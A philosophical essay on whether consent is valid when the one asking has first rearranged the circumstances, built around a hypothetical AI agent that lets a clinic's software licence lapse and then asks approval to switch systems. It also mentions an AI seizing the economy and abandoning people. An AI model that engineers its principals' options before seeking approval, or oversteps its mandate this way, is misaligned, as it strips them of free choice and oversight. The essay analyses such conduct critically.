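# Whether consent counts as genuine when the one asking has first rearranged the circumstances

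## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Consent is agreement that permits someone to do what would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. It matters in medicine, sex, contracts and the handling of personal data, and philosophers and lawyers mostly accept that it counts only when people give it freely and know enough about what they are agreeing to. Consent is harder to assess when the one asking has first changed the circumstances so that refusing would leave the other person worse off than it would have before. Courts and philosophers have long argued about such cases, which now also arise with AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on someone's behalf and sometimes stop to ask for approval.

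Suppose a clinic keeps its patient records on an old software system. On a common scale of value, keeping the old system is worth 100 to the clinic and switching to a new one is worth 80. The supplier then announces a price rise, which nobody can stop and which will reduce the old system's worth to 90, so the clinic would still rather keep it. An AI agent that looks after the clinic's software now turns off automatic renewal and lets the old licence lapse. Getting the licence back would cost 40, so refusing to switch would leave the clinic with 50. The agent asks for approval to switch, and the clinic compares 80 with 50 and says yes.

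Suppose the agent told no lies and the clinic knows exactly how the licence came to lapse. The clinic's reasoning is sound, and 80 is the best it can now get. But the day before the lapse, the clinic would have refused, and the only change since then was the agent's doing.

The agent is the proposer, the one who asks for consent, and the clinic is the approver. A preparatory action is anything the proposer does before the request that changes the consequences of accepting or refusing, such as turning off the renewal. It does not have to be planned, because an agent that let the licence lapse through a bug and asked a week later would have changed the clinic's choice just as much.

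### What consent does, and what can defeat it

In *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, Healey (2018) argues that valid consent cancels a duty that one person owes to another. If I let you practise hairdressing on me, you no longer wrong me by cutting my hair, though you may still wrong someone else. Healey thinks it is too broad to say that consent makes a wrong act right. Two surgeons who freely agree to have sex when they should be operating do not wrong each other, but they do wrong their patient. Genuine consent, in this sense, is agreement that gives permission, so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does.

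Healey adds that one person can owe another several duties, and consent may cancel only some of them. A patient who agrees to either of two operations releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but the surgeon still breaches a duty of care by choosing the one that is clearly worse for the patient. By the same logic, the clinic's approval of the switch has no obvious bearing on the lapse. The agent may have wronged the clinic by turning off the renewal, whether or not the later approval was genuine. Whether the approval permits the switch is therefore a separate question from whether the agent was entitled to turn off the renewal, and a rule could give the right answer to only one of them.

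In *Consent*, Dougherty lists among the field's standing questions how informed, free and competent a person must be for consent to be genuine. The clinic is informed and competent, so the remaining question is whether it is free. The usual threat to freedom here is coercion, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener notes that coercion invalidates consent, and reports that almost all theorists assume only a person or group can coerce, not circumstances alone. The example therefore includes two losses. The clinic loses 10 to the price rise, which the agent played no part in, and another 40 to the lapse, which the agent caused.

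A threat makes refusal worse than some baseline, the situation with which one compares the proposal. An offer makes acceptance better than the baseline and leaves refusal equal to it. The comparison is necessary because threats and offers have the same grammar, with one result if the approver agrees and another if not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* distinguishes them by whether the outcome the approver likes less is worse than the baseline. A robber's victim who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who turns down a package holiday has no holiday, which is how things normally are, so the salesman is making an offer.

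The outcome the clinic likes less is refusal, worth 50. Refusal is no loss compared with how things stand when the agent asks, so the request looks like an offer, but it is a heavy loss compared with how things stood before the agent did anything.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which set the terms for most later work, requires the coercer to convey that he *will* bring about some consequence that makes the unwanted choice less attractive. The agent conveys no such thing, because the damage is already done when it speaks and it proposes only to help. So either the request does not coerce, or the coercion lies in the earlier act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards the view that when the party making a poor offer created the conditions that make it the best available, any coercion lies in creating those conditions. This locates the wrong but does not yet tell us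 whether the consent that follows is worth anything.

Even a real threat may not invalidate consent. Kiener gives the example of a threat to break someone's windows unless they consent to something. The threat is wrongful interference, but perhaps too mild to invalidate the consent, partly because the victim could refuse and demand compensation afterwards. The same may hold for the clinic. If it could refuse, pay the 40 and recover the money from whoever runs the agent, refusing would be worth close to 90 again and its consent would be easier to accept as genuine. Without that recourse, the clinic is under real pressure to agree.

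### Four places to put the baseline

Each of the main candidates takes a sentence to state.

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began to act, with the old system worth 100.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start, with the licence intact and the price rise in force.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything except its latest action, which for a request means the world at the moment of asking, lapse included.
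- The moralized baseline is what the approver is entitled to from the proposer, whatever would in fact have happened.

The first three names come from research on AI systems and the fourth from philosophy. Philosophers contrast the moralized baseline with a descriptive one, which is what would have happened, or what normally happens, without the proposal. In the clinic's case, "without the proposal" can mean two things. If we remove only the request, the licence has still lapsed, but if we also remove everything the agent did to prepare for the request, the clinic would have its old system at the new price. In a robbery the difference goes unnoticed, because the robber does nothing before speaking that changes what the victim stands to lose.

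The moralized baseline avoids that ambiguity, but it requires us to work out what the agent owed the clinic. Presumably the agent did not owe it protection from the supplier's price rise. It was probably obliged not to cancel a licence the clinic wanted to keep, but that depends on the terms on which it managed the software.

### Consent as a rule for AI systems

A consent constraint is a rule that an AI system may do certain things only if the people affected, or their representatives, have agreed. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives it a very wide scope, in which everyone an agent's action does or might adversely affect should ideally consent to it. In Singh's example of a photo-sharing app, Alice's agent posts a picture of her with friends. The agent acts for Alice, but the post also affects her friends, so the agent should have their consent as well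 as hers.

Singh also lists the conditions for valid consent. The person must communicate it, be mentally fit, pay attention, and act on true and complete beliefs. Nobody may coerce them, the asker may not mislead them or hold them in subjection, and any legal conditions, such as age, must be met. The clinic case meets almost all of these conditions. Whether the consent is valid therefore depends on whether it was coerced, and Singh gives no baseline for deciding that. Singh does raise the related question of whether consent is right if it comes from someone desperate, but leaves it as an open research problem.

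Singh's general principle, though, applies to an earlier step than the list of criteria does. Turning off the renewal affected the clinic adversely, so the principle, read literally, required consent for that step too, and the agent broke the rule before it asked about the switch. But "adversely" needs its own baseline, and the clinic may have given a broad permission at the outset, such as "look after our software", which the agent could take to cover licences.

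*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) addresses vague permissions given to robots that pass tasks to one another. In one scenario, a resident tells a household robot to keep the house tidy, and after the task has been delegated twice, another robot is about to throw away her belongings. Haklidir proposes storing each consent as a record of who gave it, which actions it covers, where, for how long, with what exclusions, and whether the robot may pass it on. Before each action, the system computes a score between 0 and 1 from the action's irreversibility, the time since consent, the length of the delegation chain and the vagueness of the original permission. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system asks for consent again. In one example with a threshold of 0.45, giving a patient oral medicine scores 0.495 and triggers a new request, while moving a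 pillow scores 0.215 and goes ahead. Irreversible actions, such as throwing things away, need fresh consent whatever the score.

This rule governs conduct between requests, so it could catch some preparatory actions. A lapse that costs 40 to undo would probably land in the middle tier of partly reversible actions, where the outcome depends on the score. But none of the score's four quantities measures how an action affects the person's position when the next request comes. A step that is itself easy to reverse but ruins someone's bargaining position would pass. Haklidir also says that the scheme assumes the first consent was freely given, and that it cannot detect coercion arising from unequal power, such as in eldercare or at work.

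*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* addresses changes that happen after approval. An approved command can do something different by the time it runs, because the files or accounts it points to have changed. The paper's program, EffectGuard, does a trial run of a risky action, asks the human to approve the resulting effects, and checks just before execution that the real effects still fall within what was approved. With EffectGuard, the clinic would get exactly the switch it approved, but the licence would still be gone.

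Extending such rules to every earlier step would mean more requests, and Haklidir warns that people who receive too many start to approve them without reading. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs in which the agent learns what its user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. The paper leaves open where to set the threshold and whose consent governs effects on bystanders, such as the clinic's patients. With fewer requests, the agent takes more unsupervised steps before each one and so has more room for preparation.

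Another line of work tries to define what an AI must leave alone. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defines a boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the layer, learning more about the outside gives you no further information about the inside. Critch's examples, collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, used the idea in a proposal for keeping very capable AI safe. The proposal is to confine the system and take from it only plans for limited tasks that provably meet safety conditions, one of which is that the plans do not violate the natural boundaries of humans.

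Consent is an invitation to cross a boundary. Respect for boundaries alone would cover protection from violence and pandemics but not a cure for cancer, because a tumour is inside the patient's boundary. A surgeon crosses that boundary, and the compilation's author, replying to a commenter who raises the case, says this is acceptable because the patient agreed.

One part of the boundaries work applies to the period before a request. Critch holds that an AI must not interfere too much with a human's thinking about whether to correct it, and must not tamper with the person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes their ability to decide. This forbids a good deal of manipulation, but it less clearly forbids changing what the person is deciding *about*. The clinic's software might count as inside its boundary, since a firewall is one of Critch's examples, but the clinic had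 already let the agent in. And many of the things that make refusal a practical option, such as a rival bidder or a contract with a supplier, lie outside any boundary the clinic has.

The same commenter gives a larger example of this gap. An AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run things themselves, and then stops maintaining what keeps them alive. The commenter says the AI has done something evil without crossing anyone's boundary. The compilation's author answers that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the answer appeals to what the AI owed them, which is a moralized baseline and not a fact about where one system ends and another begins.

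*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a formal account of how AI systems help and fail people, comes closest to naming the problem. Its examples of coercion include one party using coercion to create the context in which another is willing to use an AI system or be subjected to one. This example covers the earlier act, but it doesn't settle the clinic's case, where people dispute whether the earlier act was coercion at all.

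### Options, beliefs and preferences

The agent could instead have got its yes by falsely telling the clinic that the licence had lapsed, or by spending months steering the staff towards liking the new system better. In *SHAPE*, a catalogue of reasons why influence may be unethical, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) separate these methods. They treat secrecy about the aim or means of influence as one kind of objection, and removing someone's options, attaching burdens to them, and bypassing the person's reason as others. They concede that the categories overlap, since a burden can be so severe that it amounts to removing the option.

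These methods need to be distinguished because their remedies differ. If the agent lied about the licence expiring, telling the truth solves the problem, because the clinic can then refuse at no loss. If the licence has really expired, refusal is still worth exactly 50 even after the agent confesses everything. Changing the clinic's preferences raises another difficulty, because it changes the scale for measuring the clinic's loss. The example keeps those preferences fixed, so the comparison between baselines is at least well defined. Real cases mix the methods. An agent that turned off the renewal and then reported only that "the licence has expired" would have changed an option and hidden a fact, and the clinic could object to either.

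### What could settle it

Philosophers' thought experiments can vary one feature, such as who caused the approver's need, while holding everything else fixed, and so show which baseline fits considered judgments. But judgments about robbers and desert islands may not carry over to software licences. Court decisions involve messy, real facts, and a judge had to decide whether an agreement stood after one side had weakened the other. Laws on permission, for instance in data protection, show whether a rule can forbid changing someone's circumstances before asking without first defining coercion. Experiments measure how people judge and respond to arranged choices, which is evidence about pressure but cannot by itself establish that a yes was valid. Formal models can be used to work out exactly what a given baseline permits, and simulations then show what an agent built on that baseline does,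 though in worlds much simpler than a clinic. Only the record of deployed agents can show whether they already change people's circumstances before asking, and whether the rules they run under would detect this.

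## Thought experiments on where the baseline lies

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay made the baseline a problem for later writers on coercion. He measures a proposal against the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each of these adjectives can express either a prediction or a moral standard. For example, teachers may expect that some pupils will cheat, while still expecting all of them not to. The two senses usually give the same baseline, as they do in a robbery, but Nozick devised cases in which they give different ones.

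In one thought experiment, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a task that the slave dislikes but prefers to a beating. In another, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 refuses to sell today unless the addict also does something disagreeable, such as beating somebody up. Zimmerman (1981) works through both cases in *Coercive Wage Offers*, assuming that morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs at all.

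| | The slave | The addict |
|---|---|---|
| What refusing brings | a beating | no dose |
| Normally expected course | a beating | a dose for $20 |
| Refusal compared with that | no worse, so an offer | worse, so a threat |
| Morally required course | no beating | no dose |
| Refusal compared with that | worse, so a threat | no worse, so an offer |
| Course the recipient prefers | the morally required one | the normally expected one |
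| Nozick's verdict | threat | threat |

Neither baseline gives Nozick the answer he wants in both cases, so he adds a rule that when the two courses of events differ, the baseline is the one the recipient prefers. A proposal is therefore a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he would be in at least one of the two courses.

Zimmerman gives a reason why the recipient's preference should decide the baseline. Once a robber's victim is facing the gun, she does what she most wants to do, so it is puzzling that she acts unfreely. But she does not want to face the choice at all. If coercion takes away freedom by pushing people into a choice they would strongly prefer to have avoided, then their preferences belong in an account of coercion.

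Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, extends the idea by letting preference decide every case, even those where the two baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can prefer almost anything. Workers would like to be paid for shirking and customers to get free electricity, so on Gorr's view every employer who fires a shirker and every utility that cuts off a non-payer would be making a coercive threat. Preference makes a poor baseline by itself, though it may be able to settle which of two baselines to use.

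### Subtracting the proposer

Ordinary price rises are a problem for using the normally expected course of events as the baseline. Harry Frankfurt objected in a 1973 essay that a merchant who raises his price makes his customers worse off than they normally are. By Nozick's test he is threatening them, though he seems only to be making a poorer offer. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, raises the same doubt about a shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it well above inflation. The new price may be unfair, but it is hard to see as a threat.

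*Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), from the same course, presents Frankfurt's alternative, which compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, there would be no goods at any price, so proposing to sell them at a higher price is still an offer. Without the robber, the victim would walk home with her wallet, so the robber's proposal is a threat.

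In the slave case, whether the owner's proposal counts as an offer or a threat depends on what we remove to set the baseline. If we remove only the proposal, the beating goes ahead, so the proposal looks like an offer. If we remove the owner altogether, there is no beating, so it is a threat. The same choice arises for the clinic, where we can remove only the software agent's request to switch systems or also remove the lapse of the licence.

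Subtracting the proposer also gives an awkward result for the addict. Without the dealer he would have no drugs, so the dealer's new demand should count as an offer. Frankfurt avoids this by adding that withholding a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the other person in his power. He has that power only if the person cannot readily get the thing elsewhere, going without it would seriously damage the person's welfare, and the proposer demands something unfair or improper in return. A butcher who raises his prices therefore makes a threat only if he is taking improper advantage of a customer who depends on him.

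The word "improper" brings a moral judgment back into an account that had seemed to do without one. Zimmerman takes Frankfurt to mean that a coercer always wrongs the victim, and replies with an example from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and may be asking for something just, but Zimmerman still thinks the threat is coercive. He treats prices more simply, holding that if the customer can buy more cheaply from someone else, the new price is merely unattractive, whatever the seller used to charge. That seems right for a competitive market, but it is less useful when there is only one possible seller.

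Frankfurt also distinguishes making a threat from coercing someone. To be coerced, in his sense, a person must act from a desire he cannot resist and would rather not be moved by. He imagines a traveller at a fork in the road who will face an avalanche if he goes left. In one version a man on the hillside will start the avalanche, and in the other it will start by itself. If the traveller's desire to live is irresistible in both, Frankfurt sees no reason to call him freer in one than in the other.

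By this reasoning, the clinic would be equally free whether its agent or the supplier had caused the loss. But Frankfurt is mainly asking how responsible people are for what they do under pressure. Someone can be equally responsible for two choices and have a complaint against another person over only one of them, and whether the other person may rely on the consent depends on that complaint.

### Keeping both baselines

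Lyons's formula of 1975, which Zimmerman quotes, keeps a moral and a factual comparison and lets either be enough. Suppose P offers Q some good x in return for y. The offer is coercive if P knows that Q is rationally reluctant to give y for x, and at least one of the following is also true:

- Q knows that he has a right to get x from P on easier terms.
- Q knows that P would have given him x on easier terms if the chance to trade it for y had not arisen.

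The slave has a right not to be beaten, so the rights clause of Lyons's formula covers him. The addict has no right to the drug, but the dealer would have sold it to him for $20 had he not seen a chance to get somebody beaten up, so the addict's case satisfies the counterfactual clause. Neither case requires a rule about preferences. The formula may still be too broad for prices, because read strictly it could also apply to a shopkeeper who charges more only because he has noticed that his customers will pay.

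Zimmerman objects that any account with two baselines needs two explanations of why coercion is wrong. If the baseline is moral, coercion can be wrong because the proposer has moved the victim away from what she was owed. A factual baseline doesn't require any such prior wrong, so it needs a different explanation. Zimmerman thinks a single explanation based on lost freedom would be better.

Lyons's counterfactual clause has an advantage in cases like the clinic's because it depends on what the proposer would have done without the prospect of this particular bargain. If the agent let the licence lapse to win approval for the switch, then without that prospect the clinic would still have its old system on the old terms. The clause is satisfied, provided the clinic knows this. If a bug caused the lapse, it would have happened anyway, so the clause does not apply and the clinic would have to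 rely on a right to the renewal.

### What the approver has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* gives the best-known moralized theory, one that uses moral facts to decide whether a proposal coerces. To coerce, a proposal must leave the person no reasonable choice but to accept, and refusing must leave her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer. Gauthier recounts two of Wertheimer's examples in *Just Bargains*. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before saving a swimmer coerces her, because swimmers have a right to more than that from lifeguards. A prosecutor who offers to drop a serious charge in return for a guilty plea to a lesser one does not coerce the defendant, even if the defendant has no better option, because the prosecutor was entitled to press the serious charge.

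The clearest argument for this view comes from a pair of cases that Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, adapts from Wertheimer. A patient urgently needs medicine. In one case, a private pharmacist charges $50 for it, a reasonable price that the patient can easily afford. In the other, a publicly funded pharmacist whose job is to dispense the medicine free demands a $50 kickback. The patient pays the same amount for the same medicine in both cases, and would have gone without it had he refused. But only the patient of the corrupt pharmacist seems entitled to his money back on the ground that he was coerced. The difference is that he already had a right to the medicine.

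An opponent could find some non-moral difference between the two pharmacies, such as how they get their funding. Garnett accepts this but answers that such a difference matters only because a difference in rights comes with it. He also specifies that the rights must hold all things considered. For example, if I refuse to let you into my walled garden until you sign a contract, I restrict your movement, but that does not make the contract invalid.

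Kiener reports a further argument from defenders of moralized theories, who hold that in many cases pressure invalidates consent only if it is also wrongful. People who deny that coercion is a moral notion often admit that they cannot directly explain when it invalidates consent, and that the explanation may need a judgement about legitimacy or about how harmful the person's alternatives were. A non-moral account could therefore identify coercion correctly and still leave open whether the clinic's agreement permits the switch.

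Wertheimer's requirement that there be no reasonable choice leaves room for judgement too. In Zimmerman's formal version of a similar condition, a proposal coerces someone only if the value to them of complying and avoiding the threatened consequence exceeds the value of refusing and suffering it by at least some positive threshold *n*. For the clinic the difference is 80 − 50 = 30, but it would have been 80 − 90 = −10 if the licence had stayed in force. Zimmerman does not say how large *n* is, and doubts that anyone can be precise about it. He has no clear view on whether a man coerces you if he threatens to throw ink on your $200 white blazer unless you give him $199.

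Wertheimer is less attached to a single baseline than this summary suggests. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another course handout, lists three that he considers: what would predictably happen without the proposal, what morality requires, and how the recipient experiences the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that his choice of baseline depends on what is at issue in the claim. He relies on the moral baseline in disputes about whether an agreement binds someone.

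### Redundancy, circularity and the policeman

Zimmerman argues that a moralized theory makes the idea of coercion redundant. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long treated their dispute over whether low wages are coercive as one about freedom. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick holds that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. On this view, nobody can tell whether the wage is coercive until they have settled what those rights are, and Zimmerman asks who would care about coercion then.

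A closely related charge is circularity. Someone who defends a system of property on the grounds that people trade under it voluntarily, and then defines voluntary trade as trade that respects those property rights, has assumed what they set out to show.

Another objection is that a moralized theory appears to reverse the order of explanation. Coercion seems to be wrong because it takes away freedom, but on a moralized theory the pressure counts as coercive because it is wrong. Zimmerman borrows a parallel from the philosopher John Harris, in which a drunk man falls face down in a puddle and a bystander could easily save him. The man will die without help, which is why his death is a consequence of the bystander's failure to act and also why the bystander has a duty to save him. The duty therefore doesn't explain why the death is a consequence of that failure.

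These objections are strongest against someone who wants to use the concept of coercion to work out what rights people have, and weaker where the rights come from elsewhere. The corrupt pharmacist's duty comes from the terms of a public job, which anyone can look up without first deciding what coercion is. Finding that the pharmacist did wrong also doesn't settle what happens to the $50, because a person can be wronged and still give valid consent if there was a reasonable way to refuse. Circularity could return for the clinic if it was pressured into signing the contract that sets out the agent's duties.

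A policeman who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" presents a different difficulty, because his words are much like the robber's but he is acting lawfully. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, considers three responses. Perhaps the policeman does something at least partly wrong, which explains why his act counts as coercion. Perhaps he does not coerce at all. Or perhaps he does, and the morality of his act is irrelevant to whether it is coercion.

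Anderson rejects the idea that the policeman does something partly wrong, because people do not usually think that threats made in defence of others are wrong even at first sight. He also rejects the idea that the policeman does not coerce. States claim a monopoly on coercion and stop private groups from using threats to enforce even admirable aims. Explaining why states may do this requires a concept that picks out the method whatever its purpose. Anderson therefore holds that the policeman coerces without doing anything even partly wrong, and he explains coercion in terms of the power that one person has over another.

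Defenders of moralized theories can accept much of this and reply that it concerns a different question. The gunman who drops his weapon has not given anyone permission for anything, and he could not use the policeman's threat to get out of a binding agreement. Garnett proposes two concepts of coercion. One is a kind of wrong that helps determine whether people are bound by what they agreed to, and Garnett thinks the moralized theory is broadly correct about it. The other is the bad condition of being subject to someone else's will, which can occur even when nobody's rights are violated. Garnett's examples include a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, to a buyer who bears no direct responsibility for his poverty.

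I find this division persuasive for the policeman, and Anderson concedes nearly the same point for agreements. Contracts and marriages depend on conventions, which may also determine what interference makes an agreement invalid, so Anderson thinks a normative judgement is unavoidable there. The clinic's approval is more like a contract than a surrender at gunpoint.

### How bad the alternatives are

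Joel Feinberg (1986) asked how much pressure a proposal puts on a person, given how bad that person thinks the alternatives are. In his best-known example, a woman's child will die without treatment that she cannot afford, and a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for it if she has sex with him. The proposal is an offer relative to the normally expected course of events, in which the child dies, and also relative to the moralized baseline if the millionaire owes her nothing. Feinberg still calls it coercive, because her only alternative to complying is unacceptable. Kiener notes that, on Feinberg's view, the proposal can be coercive even if the millionaire had no control over her situation.

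Feinberg accepts that the millionaire's proposal also gives the woman a way out she lacked before, so he calls it a freedom-enhancing coercive offer. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, he thinks the effect of her consent depends on the legal purpose. Her consent may be voluntary enough to clear the millionaire of a sex crime but not to bind her to a contract.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some consequences of defining coercion by pressure as troubling. Very tempting offers can be coercive if they exert as much pressure as threats do, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back, if that person fears it enough. Wertheimer replies with the example of a patient with gangrene who must agree to an amputation or probably die. She has no reasonable choice either, but nobody thinks the surgeon operates without valid consent. If bad alternatives were enough to invalidate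 consent, much of emergency medicine would be impossible.

Gauthier thinks the patient and the mother differ in what keeps them from the outcome they most want. Disease prevents the patient from living with both legs, whereas the mother can't get her child the operation without the sex only because surgery is expensive and the state won't pay for it. Wertheimer's claim that the millionaire leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be depends on assuming that she has no right to health care for her child. Gauthier adds that allowing such bargains may create a market that keeps the poorest people in the position that makes them accept. This is a fair objection to the rights Wertheimer assumes, but someone who assumes different rights can still accept his theory.

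Feinberg's test is weak when the proposer has arranged the circumstances beforehand. The clinic chooses between 80 and 50 whether its agent caused the lapse or the supplier withdrew the old licence, so the pressure is the same. A test of pressure alone would not distinguish an honest adviser who arrives after the supplier's withdrawal from the agent that caused the loss.

### When every arrangement counts as coercive

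A descriptive account can also go wrong by leaving the choice of baseline open. In 1923 the American law professor Robert Hale argued that markets are full of coercion. Property is a right to exclude, enforced by the state, and it lets owners set terms for people who need what they own. Workers have a similar power because they can withhold their labour. Hale used "coercion" descriptively, without implying criticism, and concluded that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would neither increase nor reduce the constraint.

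The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Are markets coercive?* (2026), calls this "baseline nihilism". Every arrangement restricts somebody's options compared with some other possible arrangement, so if any alternative can serve as the baseline, coercion is everywhere. Zwolinski tests the argument on rights over one's own body. These are also rights to exclude, and the state enforces them, so a person who refuses to donate a kidney or to have sex would be coercing whoever wanted the kidney or the sex. Hale could reply that he is only describing these arrangements, but then his description gives no reason to object to one over another.

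Zwolinski's solution is to identify coercion without moral premises, then grade how much it matters by the importance of the options lost, the alternatives that remain, and how directly one person controls another. A company town with a single employer paying subsistence wages does badly on all three, while a competitive labour market with a safety net does much better. This grading seems useful for comparing institutions, but a rule about consent still needs a threshold, because the system asking for approval has to determine whether a yes is enough to proceed.

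### How a proposer can move the baseline

Suppose Nozick's slave owner had never beaten his slave before. If he says he will beat the slave tomorrow unless the slave does the task, he makes a threat by any baseline. If he first beats the slave every morning for a year, the same proposal becomes an offer when measured against what normally happens, so his worse behaviour has turned a threat into an offer. An AI agent could do the same to the clinic by regularly letting licences lapse, because lapsed licences would become part of the clinic's normal course of events.

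Nozick's preference rule protects the slave from this manoeuvre because the slave prefers the morally required baseline, which stays the same. The rule doesn't protect the addict. If the dealer stops selling for long enough that going without becomes normal, and only then demands that the addict beat someone up in return for a dose, the addict gets nothing under either the normal or the morally required baseline. He has no better baseline to prefer, so the demand that was a threat in the original case becomes an offer.

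A moralized baseline cannot be moved in this way. A year of beatings gives the owner no right to continue, and repeated lapses do not reduce what the agent owed the clinic. But using this baseline requires somebody to say what the agent owed. The clinic's contract might settle that, but a contract may not cover renewals, and a proposer who gets the clinic to sign weaker terms in advance does change what the clinic is entitled to. Where people disagree about rights, as Gauthier and Wertheimer do about health care, they will also disagree about the baseline.

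Some descriptive comparisons also take the proposer's earlier conduct into account, if they reach back far enough. Lyons's counterfactual clause still covers the dealer who stopped selling in order to make his later demand, because without the prospect of that demand he would have gone on charging $20. Gorr, who denies that coercion is a moral notion, discusses a provider who takes $5,000 for an important service and later refuses to perform it without another $5,000. If the customer refuses the second demand, he stays where he already is, without the first $5,000 or the service. Gorr answers that the assessment should include the provider's original agreement, because it began the sequence of events that would leave the customer with neither. In his own account of coercive offers, Zimmerman also looks beyond the proposal, to whether the proposer is actively keeping the other person out of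 a better position.

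## Thought experiments in which the proposer created the need

Zimmerman accepts that Nozick's slave owner is making a genuine offer but still thinks it coerces the slave. To explain why without appealing to anyone's rights, he says the slave would much prefer a different starting point, in which he was free and nobody could put such a choice to him.

Most people who receive an offer can imagine a better starting point, so Zimmerman has to say which starting points count. On his 1981 account, an offer is coercive if it meets two conditions.

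- **Feasibility:** when the proposer makes the offer, there is another possible starting situation that the approver strongly prefers to the actual one. "Possible" here means historically, technologically and economically possible.
- **Prevention:** the proposer actively keeps the approver out of that situation.

He also considers requiring that the proposer did this in order to make the approver vulnerable to the offer. He thinks some cases need this intention condition, but he can't say whether all do.

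The clinic is at 50 when its agent asks to switch systems, and switching would bring it to 80, so the request is a genuine offer. But the clinic would have been at 90 if the agent had not turned off the licence renewal. If that difference of 40 is enough for a strong preference, the request is also coercive.

Zimmerman's feasibility condition counts the proposer's costs only when the proposer is merely failing to help, and ignores them when the proposer is actively preventing the better situation. Otherwise, the high cost to the owner of freeing the slave could make freedom infeasible. The company running the clinic's agent could not excuse itself by saying that the licence costs 40 to restore. But suppose the supplier never reissues lapsed licences, so that nobody can bring the old system back by the time the agent asks. Read literally, the condition then fails and the offer does not coerce,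 though it would if the old system could be restored. Zimmerman says elsewhere in the paper that prevention requires only that the approver would have had the better situation but for the proposer's obstacles. If we read feasibility in the same way, as what was possible before the proposer interfered, the condition is met even when the sabotage cannot be undone.

### Varying who caused the need

Zimmerman credits his main pair of cases to the philosopher Stephen Stich. In the first, factory owner A kidnaps a worker from the mainland and abandons him on an island beach. The next day A offers him a job in A's factory, where the jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. The worker will starve if he refuses. In the second case, B, who owns the only other factory on the island, comes across the worker before A returns and makes him the same kind of offer. The jobs in B's factory are just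 as bad as those in A's.

Two owners, A and B, offer a worker stranded on a beach equally poor terms. He is equally desperate in both cases, and the only difference is that A put him there. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the worker but only A coerces him. If the wage is unfair, both wrong him by offering it, but A has also put him in a position where he has to accept it.

Not everyone agrees that the origin of the need matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan McGregor's view that coercion in markets is the use of superior bargaining power. The weaker party must depend on the stronger one, and the stronger party must have some influence over whether the weaker one suffers a serious evil and must take advantage of this. B seems to meet that description as well as A does. Zimmerman concedes that a worker washed ashore by a storm would be just as unfree to look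 for better work. He replies that he is asking whether a particular person coerced the worker, and for that question it matters whether another person created the obstacle.

A similar pair of cases separates whether an offer is coercive from whether the resulting agreement binds. In one, a man throws someone into the water and then demands his life savings for a rescue that would be little trouble. In the other, a passer-by finds the person drowning and demands the same price. Zimmerman thinks that only the man who threw him in makes a coercive offer, but that the promise to the passer-by is probably just as void because the terms are so exploitative. So even if the clinic's agent had nothing to do with the lapse, the clinic's approval might be void for another reason, such as a ruinous fee for the switch.

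The proposer doesn't have to cause the emergency. Suppose he knows that someone who can't swim is going boating, and he takes the life jacket out of the boat. The boat then capsizes, and he offers an easy rescue in exchange for the person's life savings. Zimmerman counts this as coercive, even though the proposer only removed a protection. An agent would be in much the same position if it deleted the clinic's backups, a power cut later destroyed the original records, and the agent then offered an expensive recovery service.

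Zimmerman uses two penicillin cases to vary how a proposer gained his power. One seller quietly buys up the whole supply and charges an infected patient an outrageous price. Another charges the same price after an accident has destroyed everyone else's stock. Zimmerman is inclined to say the first seller coerces the patient and the second only exploits him. The patient faces the same monopoly when each seller names his price, so the cases differ only in what happened earlier. A stepwise inaction baseline, which removes only the proposer's latest action, would not distinguish the cases.

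Zimmerman also takes over two cases from Lyons. In one, a man has owed money for so long that the lender has given up hope, and he now offers to repay it if the lender does a disagreeable job. In the other, a dictator abolishes his subjects' civil liberties and then restores those liberties one at a time in return for unpleasant tasks. Lyons explained both cases by what the debtor and the dictator ought to have done. Zimmerman replies that each of them is keeping the other side out of a position it strongly prefers, and that the dictator also removed his subjects from it. The cases therefore don't require a moralized baseline, though they don't rule one out.

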